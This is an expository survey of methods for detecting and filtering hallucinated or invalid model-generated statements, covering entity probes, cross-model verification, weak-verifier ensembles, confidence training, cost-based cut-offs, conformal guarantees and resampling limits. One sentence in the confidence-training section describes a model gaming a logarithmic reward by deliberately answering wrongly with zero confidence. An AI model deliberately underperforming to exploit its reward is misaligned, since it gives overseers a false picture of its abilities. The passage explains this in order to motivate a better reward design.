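Long answers mix true and false claims, so a single score for the whole text isn't much use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token and flag invented entities, meaning names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by picking out the entities in each answer and searching the web for evidence. The training data for the two main models contained about 25,000 responses.

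Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The training loss therefore gives growing weight to the highest token score within each entity. A false entity needs at least one high-scoring token, while every token in a true entity should score low.

The table compares these probes with perplexity on the same entities or answers. The LoRA probe also includes small trainable adjustments to the language model. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical conversations.

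| Test set and model | Perplexity | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
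| MATH, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The comparison was fair to perplexity because Obeso and colleagues scored each entity by its most surprising token. The surrounding text therefore couldn't dilute the signal, as it does when perplexity is averaged over a long answer. Semantic entropy, which needs ten extra samples per entity, had a slightly higher AUROC than perplexity on two of the four long-answer tests and a lower one on the other two.

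If a user accepts losing 10% of the supported entities in Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers, the LoRA probe removes 72% of the hallucinated entities and perplexity removes 30%. The odds that an entity is supported therefore rise by a factor of 0.90/0.28 = 3.2 when it passes the probe's filter, but only by a factor of 0.90/0.70 = 1.3 when it passes the perplexity filter.

On LongFact and HealthBench, part of the probes' lead over perplexity may come from learning Claude's labeling habits. The researchers told Claude to be skeptical of very specific or obscure claims and to answer "Insufficient Information" if it couldn't verify them, and they counted that answer as a hallucination. A probe trained on these labels can learn to flag obscure true claims, which raises its score when the test labels make the same mistake. Perplexity doesn't get this advantage because it isn't trained on the labels.

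This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also did better on TriviaQA and MATH, where the labels came from known answers. MATH is the stronger evidence because the probes had no mathematical training examples. TriviaQA was part of the training mix, and its test questions were unusually clear-cut because the researchers kept only those that a model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

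A probe trained on one model's answers usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its normal performance when tested on another model's answers. Every probe did worse on larger models' answers, which fits the earlier evidence that better generators make errors that are harder to detect. Probes trained only on short trivia answers were about 0.10 AUROC behind on long ones. Labels therefore seem to transfer better between models than from short answers to long ones.

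*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) is a more recent example of the same division of labor. Its detector learns from an outside language model's labels but doesn't need that model after training.

Entity detectors are less suited to everyday generalities. Bhagavatula and colleagues print a GPT-3 statement, "Board games can be attached to the wall", that contains no invented name or date. Obeso and colleagues also note that an answer can connect real entities falsely, for example by claiming that a scientist joined a real academy in the wrong year. Claude sometimes labeled the whole phrase in such cases, but their method doesn't target them reliably.

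### Language models checking one another

A user can also ask a separate language model to judge each statement, which requires no training. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine tasks. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then labeled an answer correct or incorrect. The true labels came from answer keys or, for puzzles with several solutions, from programs that checked whether the answer followed the rules.

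Models were poor at checking their own answers. Verifier gain, the precision after filtering minus the base rate, was smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged answers from other models in the same family, and generally largest when it judged answers from other families. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

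A verifier can accept nearly all correct answers and still be almost useless as a filter if it also accepts most of the wrong ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right. If the model checks itself and accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, precision rises only to 73%. If a model from another family checks the answers instead and accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, precision rises to 84%.

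Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. First, some reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Second, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when a solver's answers resembled their own, even if the solver came from another family. In the Qwen models, post-training for reasoning reduced the gains from self-checking and increased the gains from checking other families' answers.

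The type of task matters even more for filtering factual statements. Verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with Sudoku. Gains were smaller on commonsense questions and on questions that require specialist knowledge, because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a verifier that has never learned about solenodons can't work out whether they are venomous.

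It is better not to filter a collection with the model that wrote it. The sizes of the gains are probably out of date, since the largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters and much stronger ones now exist. A stronger verifier should get more facts right, but it may still make some of the same factual errors as the generator if both were trained on similar text.

### Combining many weak verifiers

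If no single verifier is good enough, a user can combine several. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 open models, some of them prompted judges and others reward models, which learn to score answers from examples of better and worse ones. A simple average of their scores gives bad verifiers as much influence as good ones. Weights learned from labels for the whole test set worked well, but accuracy dropped by about 20 points when the researchers used labels for only 1% of it.

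Their system, Weaver, estimates how accurate each verifier is mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, discards poor verifiers, and assumes that the remaining ones make their mistakes independently. In a simplified case where each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, two verifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree at a rate that satisfies:

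2 · agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, where a is A's accuracy, so A is 90% accurate if it does better than chance. The same method gives 80% for B and 60% for C, without using any labels.

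These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. A vote from A changes the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, a vote from B by 4 and a vote from C by 1.5. If the odds start even and A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the odds become 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5. The answer then has a 60% probability of being right, so the weighted vote accepts it although the majority rejects it.

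Weaver allows a verifier's accuracy to differ between right and wrong answers. It estimates quantities such as the share of right answers from a small labeled sample, which can have as few as 5 to 10 questions. In the test, Weaver chose one of 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics and academic knowledge.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
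| Model checks its own answers | 68.2% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Best-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The figure for self-checking is the mean of the four benchmark results, because the average that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report, 66.9%, doesn't match those results. By either average, self-checking did not help here, as Lu and colleagues would predict.

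Weaver's result is remarkable for so few labels, but it may overstate what they can achieve. One refinement groups questions by the share of their answers that are correct and fits a separate model to each group. A user without labels wouldn't know those shares, and the main results may rely on this refinement. Many reward models also learn from human preferences, so "few labels" refers only to new labels for the task.

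The independence assumption is a bigger concern for a filter. If several verifiers make the same mistakes, Weaver will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Adding more verifiers brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

Running 33 models on every statement in a large collection would take a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using 99.97% less computation for verification. It is close in size to the RoBERTa critic that West and colleagues trained on 8,000 human labels, but its labels came from a committee of models.

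### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence does poorly in Li and colleagues' comparison, but a model can learn to do it better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. In their method, RLCR, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns only 0.20. With honest confidence, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so better answers always earn more.

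That last property depends on the penalty having a limit. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would score higher, at 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a dedicated classifier, a critic trained on automatic labels. The classifier started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the generator. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. A program checked the mathematical answers. The table shows AUROC.

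| Source of the score | HotpotQA | Other datasets | Mathematics | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Dedicated classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Each "Other datasets" column shows how well the method to its left worked on subjects it was not trained on. On mathematics, the dedicated classifier was far better than token probability. On HotpotQA, token probability ranked answers better than every other method, including the classifier trained for that task, but its calibration error was 0.36, compared with 0.07 for the classifier and 0.03 for RLCR.

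Grading by exact match may have inflated likelihood's measured performance on HotpotQA. A correct answer in unusual words has a low probability and is also marked wrong, so its low score counts as a correct detection. In mathematics, the model has usually derived its result before it writes the final answer, so the probability of the final tokens mostly reflects how reliably the model copies that result.

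RLCR's main advantage is on unfamiliar subjects, where it ranked answers better than the classifier after both kinds of training. A version with an extra round of supervised training matched the classifier on mathematics, at 0.78, and reached 0.66 on other datasets, but its accuracy on those datasets was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training. RLCR is also less convenient for filtering an existing collection, because it trains a model to judge its own answers. These experiments didn't test it on another model's statements.

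### Where human labels still add something

Human verdicts add little if a program can check the result, since people would only label the same outputs more slowly. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in a text's missing tokens in any order rather than left to right. In Sudoku puzzles, where every cell can be checked against the unique solution, a linear probe separated wrong cells from right ones with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the model's token confidence. The researchers also trained a verifier on four solutions to each of 2,000 grade-school math problems, labeled by whether the final answer was right. Choosing the best of four new solutions with this verifier raised accuracy on such problems from 68.7% to 82.2%, while a search guided by the model's own confidence reached 72.6% with the same compute.

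For facts documented on the web, a model with a search engine can do most of the labeling, but people are still useful for checking its labels. Obeso and colleagues had a person verify 50 of Claude's labels, and 84% matched. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%. When they inserted errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

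If 80% of the entities in a collection are true, those error rates mean that Claude would correctly flag 16% of all entities as hallucinated and wrongly flag another 13%, so nearly half of the flagged entities would be true. This estimate is rough because inserted errors may differ from natural ones, but it suggests that people would help most by reviewing a sample of the flagged entities instead of labeling everything from scratch.

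The case for human labels is strongest for everyday generalities, because their validity depends partly on human judgment. Annotators have to decide whether board games "can" be attached to a wall, or how often something must happen to be generally true. A prompted model may decide differently even if it has all the relevant facts. A few hundred labels could reveal such a difference, and Xiao and colleagues' critic needed only about 700 to recalibrate its scores on a new dataset.

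It is less clear whether thousands of labels for training a critic are still worthwhile. Without critic training, GPT-3.5 nearly matched Vera on ComVE's simple pairs, though Vera had a clear lead on the single statements of CommonsenseQA 2.0. Prompted models have improved greatly since, so that lead may well have disappeared. None of the newer experiments uses the same human-judged everyday statements to compare a current prompted model with a critic trained on human labels.

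## Where should the cut-off be set?

The best cut-off depends on how the harm done by keeping an invalid statement compares with the loss from discarding a valid one.

### A rule from two costs

Let c_keep be the cost of keeping an invalid statement and c_discard the cost of discarding a valid one. A calibrated critic gives a statement a probability p of being valid. Keeping it costs (1 − p) · c_keep on average, and discarding it costs p · c_discard. Keeping is cheaper when

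(1 − p) · c_keep < p · c_discard

which rearranges to

p > c_keep / (c_keep + c_discard)

The cut-off depends only on how bad it is to keep an invalid statement compared with discarding a valid one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If keeping an invalid statement is four times as bad, the cut-off is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Suppose a calibrated critic sorts 1,000 statements into four groups, with invented numbers:

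| Score | Statements | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 140 |

With costs of 4 and 1, the possible cut-offs compare as follows:

| Groups kept | Invalid kept | Valid discarded | Total cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 250 | 0 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 0.70 and above | 110 | 60 | 500 | 86% |
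| 0.85 and above | 50 | 200 | 400 | 92% |
| 0.95 only | 20 | 370 | 450 | 95% |
| None | 0 | 750 | 750 | – |

The cut-off of 0.8 falls between the second and third groups and gives the lowest loss. Precision at this cut-off is 92% rather than 80% because 0.8 is the minimum for each statement kept, while precision is an average over all of them. Choosing a cut-off only to reach 95% precision would discard too many statements.

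A user without calibrated scores can apply the same rule to a labeled sample. Tightening the cut-off is worthwhile as long as it removes fewer than c_keep/c_discard valid statements for each invalid one. For the GPT-3 triples, if c_keep/c_discard is 4, the best tested cut-off would be the one that keeps 4.4 million, since tightening to the next one removes 5.0 valid triples for each invalid one.

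Unlike a ranking, a fixed cut-off depends on how well the critic's scores are calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.8, an overconfident critic would keep some statements whose calibrated scores are below 0.8. Liu and colleagues didn't tune Vera's cut-off because they found that 0.5 was usually close to the best cut-off for separating valid from invalid statements. That finding only helps users who consider keeping an invalid statement and rejecting a valid one about equally bad.

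A change in the base rate also breaks calibration. Suppose a critic is calibrated on a collection of statements that is half valid, and a user applies it to one that is 80% valid. If the errors are otherwise of the same kind, the odds that a statement with a given score is valid are four times as high as before. A score of 0.5 now corresponds to a 0.8 probability of being valid, so a user who wants to accept only statements with at least that probability should set the cut-off at a score of 0.5.

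The rule gives each mistake a fixed weight, but in a real collection, losing one of ten similar statements about umbrellas matters less than losing the only statement about solenodons.

### What errors cost a model that trains on the text

Many generated collections are used as training data. West and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on their collection before and after filtering, with one pass over the data each time. People then judged each model's inferences for 1,000 new combinations of event and relation.

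| Training collection | Triples | Accepted in the collection | Accepted from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5M | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, looser filter | 4.4M | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5M | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Human-written | 0.6M | 86.8% | 81.5% |

The strictest filter produced the best of the three models, even though that model was trained on the fewest of GPT-3's triples and had the least training. The differences between the models are larger than sampling error would explain. Some of the quality came from the training itself, since GPT-3's acceptance rate on the same task was only 73.3%, lower than even that of the model trained on its unfiltered output.

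These results give a rough idea of how the harm from an invalid triple compares with the benefit of a valid one. Tightening the cut-off from 4.4 million triples to 2.5 million discarded about 1.6 million valid triples and 0.28 million invalid ones, or 5.7 valid for each invalid, yet the trained model improved by 4.6 points. An invalid triple in that range therefore seems to have done more harm than 5.7 valid ones did good, which implies a cut-off of at least 0.85. The best cut-off may have been stricter than any the researchers tried.

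But the judges rated only whether each inference was acceptable. A model that always gave safe, dull inferences would score well on this measure, so the measure may understate the value of the discarded valid triples.

I2D2 trains its generator on the generator's own statements that the critic has approved. The first round of this training raised the share of valid statements before filtering by 13 percentage points, and the second raised it by 4. Bhagavatula and colleagues stopped there because of limited resources, and they expect further rounds to help less. Every retrained generator was trained on filtered statements, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from training on short general statements.

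False positives also do more harm when generation and checking are repeated in a loop. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such loops, points out that an accepted error affects both the current collection and what the generator writes next, so the generator may repeat and reinforce it.

### Wrong examples and missing ones

A stricter filter removes valid and invalid statements together, so these experiments can't separate the harm of losing valid statements from the harm of keeping invalid ones. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately, using computer programs instead of statements. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote 48 solutions per training problem, and the researchers used tests to identify the correct ones. They then built several training sets of 944 solutions each, keeping the number of solutions to any given problem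 the same across sets.

In one training set, wrong solutions replaced a quarter of the correct ones. After training on this set, the model solved 1.58 percentage points fewer new problems than after training on correct solutions only (95% interval 0.95 to 2.23). Another set was filled from a quarter of each problem's correct solutions, as if a filter had wrongly rejected the rest. This lowered the result by only 0.03 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.74 to a gain of 0.63.

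A rerun of the experiment on different hardware included two further training sets, which show why missing solutions cost so little.

| Training set | Change from 944 correct solutions |
|---|---|
| 708 correct, 236 wrong | −2.17 points |
| 708 correct | −0.91 points |
| 708 correct, 236 of them included twice | +0.40 points |

Removing 236 correct solutions lowered performance by 0.91 points, though the interval just includes zero. Adding 236 wrong ones to the remaining 708 lowered it by another 1.27. If these estimates are right, adding a wrong solution does about 1.4 times as much harm as losing a correct one, which puts the best cut-off at 0.58. But when copies of other correct solutions replaced the missing ones, the 0.91-point loss disappeared. In that case, discarding a correct solution does almost no harm, and the best cut-off is close to 1.

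The cut-off should depend as much on the number of usable solutions as on the harm done by wrong ones. A strict cut-off makes sense if a generator can easily replace whatever the filter discards, but the cut-off should be looser if the collection is small and fixed.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in training sets of 1,300, and the benefit of training was nearly proportional to that share. Training raised the model's solve rate by 7.39 points when every solution was correct, 3.59 points when half were, and 1.89 points when a quarter were.

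These results apply only partly to statements. Correct programs for the same problem are largely interchangeable, since the model learns much the same skill from each, and the experiment never removed a problem altogether. True statements often can't replace one another. If a filter rejects "Solenodons are venomous", that fact may be lost from the collection, and statements about other animals won't restore it. The GPT-3 triples are an intermediate case. Losing one of six reasonable inferences about an event does little harm, but West and colleagues note that a strict critic may reject every inference for some inputs.

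The errors also differ, because a program with one bug is mostly correct, whereas a short false statement may contain nothing worth learning except its grammar. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on wrong solutions that passed at least half of the tests, and it still improved by 2.11 points. Training on wrong solutions that only had to be syntactically valid didn't help.

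Rejecting correct answers can also do harm if the filter's output serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training then makes the model less likely to write the correct solutions that the filter rejects, instead of only leaving them out of the data. Zhou and colleagues tested this with error rates of 25% in one direction or the other. On the true tests, the model's solutions during training scored 0.696 with an accurate filter, 0.629 when the filter accepted some wrong solutions and 0.608 when it rejected some correct ones. Rejecting correct solutions also looked worse on new problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

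### Statements as background for an answer

A model can also use filtered statements as background when it answers a question. When Vera filtered Rainier's statements at a cut-off of 0.5, they improved accuracy by 4.4 points instead of 1.3. The invalid statements had evidently cancelled most of the benefit of the valid ones.

Losing a valid statement does little harm here, because the model can still try to answer without it, while a false statement can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A cut-off above 0.5 might therefore have worked better, but the experiment used only 0.5.

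### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Costs are often hard to estimate, and a user may prefer to set a limit on errors. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labeled examples to meet such a limit without assuming that the scores are calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to answers that contain several claims. Their method removes doubtful claims so that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is correct. It has five steps:

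1. Collect n answers, split them into claims and have people label each claim.
2. Score every claim, for example by counting how many of five further answers to the same question also contain it.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If an answer correctly calls Abraham Lincoln the 16th US president but puts his birth in Idaho, the cut-off has to be just above the score of the Idaho claim.
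4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest. If the acceptable error rate is α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Remove every claim below that cut-off from new answers, and merge the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose nine labeled answers need cut-offs of at least 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and the user wants 80% of answers to be free of errors. The cut-off is then the eighth-lowest value, 0.70, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. The 10 counts the nine labeled answers plus a new answer, whose lowest safe cut-off is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its lowest safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has an 80% chance of being in one of the first eight places, where 0.70 is strict enough.

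The argument works for any score, even a random one, but the method removes more claims when the score is poor. A 95% target also requires at least 19 labeled answers, because (n + 1) × 0.95 can't exceed n, the number of labeled answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 and labeled 50 answers from each of three datasets themselves. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to about 80%. The share rose by about 15 points for both Natural Questions, where the method removed a quarter of the claims, and mathematics, where it removed a tenth.

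The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labeled answers and many new questions, so it can fail for a particular set. When the researchers repeatedly split each dataset into 25 answers for setting the cut-off and 25 for testing it, the measured share had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because the test halves were so small. The guarantee also doesn't cover each subject separately, so answers about famous people could nearly always be correct while those about obscure people often contain errors.

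This method limits how often an answer contains any false claim, which isn't the same as precision. For a collection of separate statements, *Conformal Alignment* (2024) fits better. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of kept outputs that are bad (one minus precision, on average). If scores were calibrated, keeping only outputs that score at least 1 − α would also hold that rate to α. *Conformal Alignment* tried this thresholding with a language model's own confidence, and the error rate exceeded the limit. Thresholding also found fewer of the good outputs, despite letting through more bad ones.

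### When the guarantee fails

Conformal methods assume that labeled and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* lists ordinary changes that can violate this assumption, such as differently phrased questions, a new language model or a new tool for splitting answers into claims.

Even a change in the generator's settings can make a cut-off less reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory. These changes altered the scores even when the questions came from the same source, so evaluations that used only one configuration substantially overstated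 how reliable the methods would be in use. A generator that is retrained after every round, as in I2D2, changes much more, and a user who wants a guarantee would need new labels each time.

Later methods address the damage that filtering can do to an answer. Removing a step from a mathematical argument can leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to claims that depend on one another. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtering often makes answers incomplete or unhelpful, and that having a language model repair the text can introduce new false claims. Its method adjusts the distribution from which the model draws its answers, using the labeled examples, so no separate filtering step is needed.

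These problems matter less for a collection of independent statements, where removing one leaves the others intact. The need for recent, representative labels remains.

### Generating more and filtering harder

If a strict filter discards too many statements, generating more can make up for the loss, as long as the new statements resemble the old ones. Ten times as many statements from the same source, put through the same filter, give about ten times as many valid statements at the same precision.

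Precision falls if the user removes duplicates and the generator runs out of new true statements. Suppose a generator can write 20 true statements about bicycles, all equally often, and never makes the same false statement twice. Of its output, 60% is true, and the filter accepts 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. After 100 attempts, the filter has kept about 17 different true statements and 4 false ones. After 1,000 attempts, it has kept 18 true ones and 40 false ones. With the same filter, precision has dropped from 81% to 31%.

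A similar problem arises when a user needs one output per prompt and keeps sampling until the filter accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a version in which a model makes N attempts and the user picks one of the accepted outputs at random. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that an attempt passes the filter is

s = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

and the chance of ending up with a right answer is

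(p·TPR / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the precision formula with p as the base rate. It doesn't depend on N, so it limits the success rate that resampling can reach. This limit matters little with few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the average FPR, which is 5 percentage points for five attempts and an average FPR of 1%.

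Suppose half of the questions are easy, with p = 0.6, and half are hard, with p = 0.05. The filter accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The last two columns give the average value per question if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1 or −2.

| Attempts | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Precision | Value, cost 1 | Value, cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
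| 1 | 29% | 7% | 64% | 81% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 54% | 21% | 24% | 72% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 62% | 36% | 2% | 63% | 0.26 | −0.10 |

Most easy questions get an accepted answer within a few attempts. Further attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Five attempts are the best of these options if right and wrong answers count equally, and one attempt is best if a wrong answer counts twice as much as a right one.

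Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They sampled solutions until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong increased with the number of attempts, because the problems left after the early attempts were the hard ones. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation was free. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

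Weaker models also produced more false positives. For some of them, the solutions that passed the standard tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match that accuracy. The decline was much faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. Their experiments covered only programming, but the limit on resampling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any filter that sometimes accepts errors.

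*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that is useful for spotting suspicious outputs. If a model solves a problem with probability α, the filter wrongly accepts a fraction ε of incorrect solutions, and a fraction ρ of all attempts pass, then an accepted solution is wrong with probability

(1 − α) · ε / ρ

If a filter accepts 1% of wrong solutions (ε) and one attempt in 50 passes (ρ = 2%), the accepted solution has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Human experts did find more errors in accepted mathematical solutions that had taken more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem. A user filtering statements could likewise distrust an accepted statement if the filter rejected nearly everything else from the same prompt.

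Sampling more attempts helps more when the filter is more precise. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* compared 8 and 32 attempts per training problem while keeping the size of the training set the same. With a filter that required solutions to pass every test, the extra attempts improved the trained model by 1.62 points. With a filter that accepted partly working solutions, they improved it by 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. The strict filter with 8 attempts also produced a better model than the lenient filter with 32.

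Running the same critic on a statement again is unlikely to help much, because the critic tends to repeat its mistakes. A check that makes different mistakes is more promising. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used a trained model to choose among 64 programs for difficult contest problems. Its choice was correct 6.3% of the time, compared with 18.1% when the researchers first discarded programs that failed any of ten quick tests. Most of the improvement came from the tests, since the most common surviving program was correct 17.1% of the time. Everyday statements have no equally quick and reliable test, so a second filter for them would probably have to be another critic or a prompted model from a different family.
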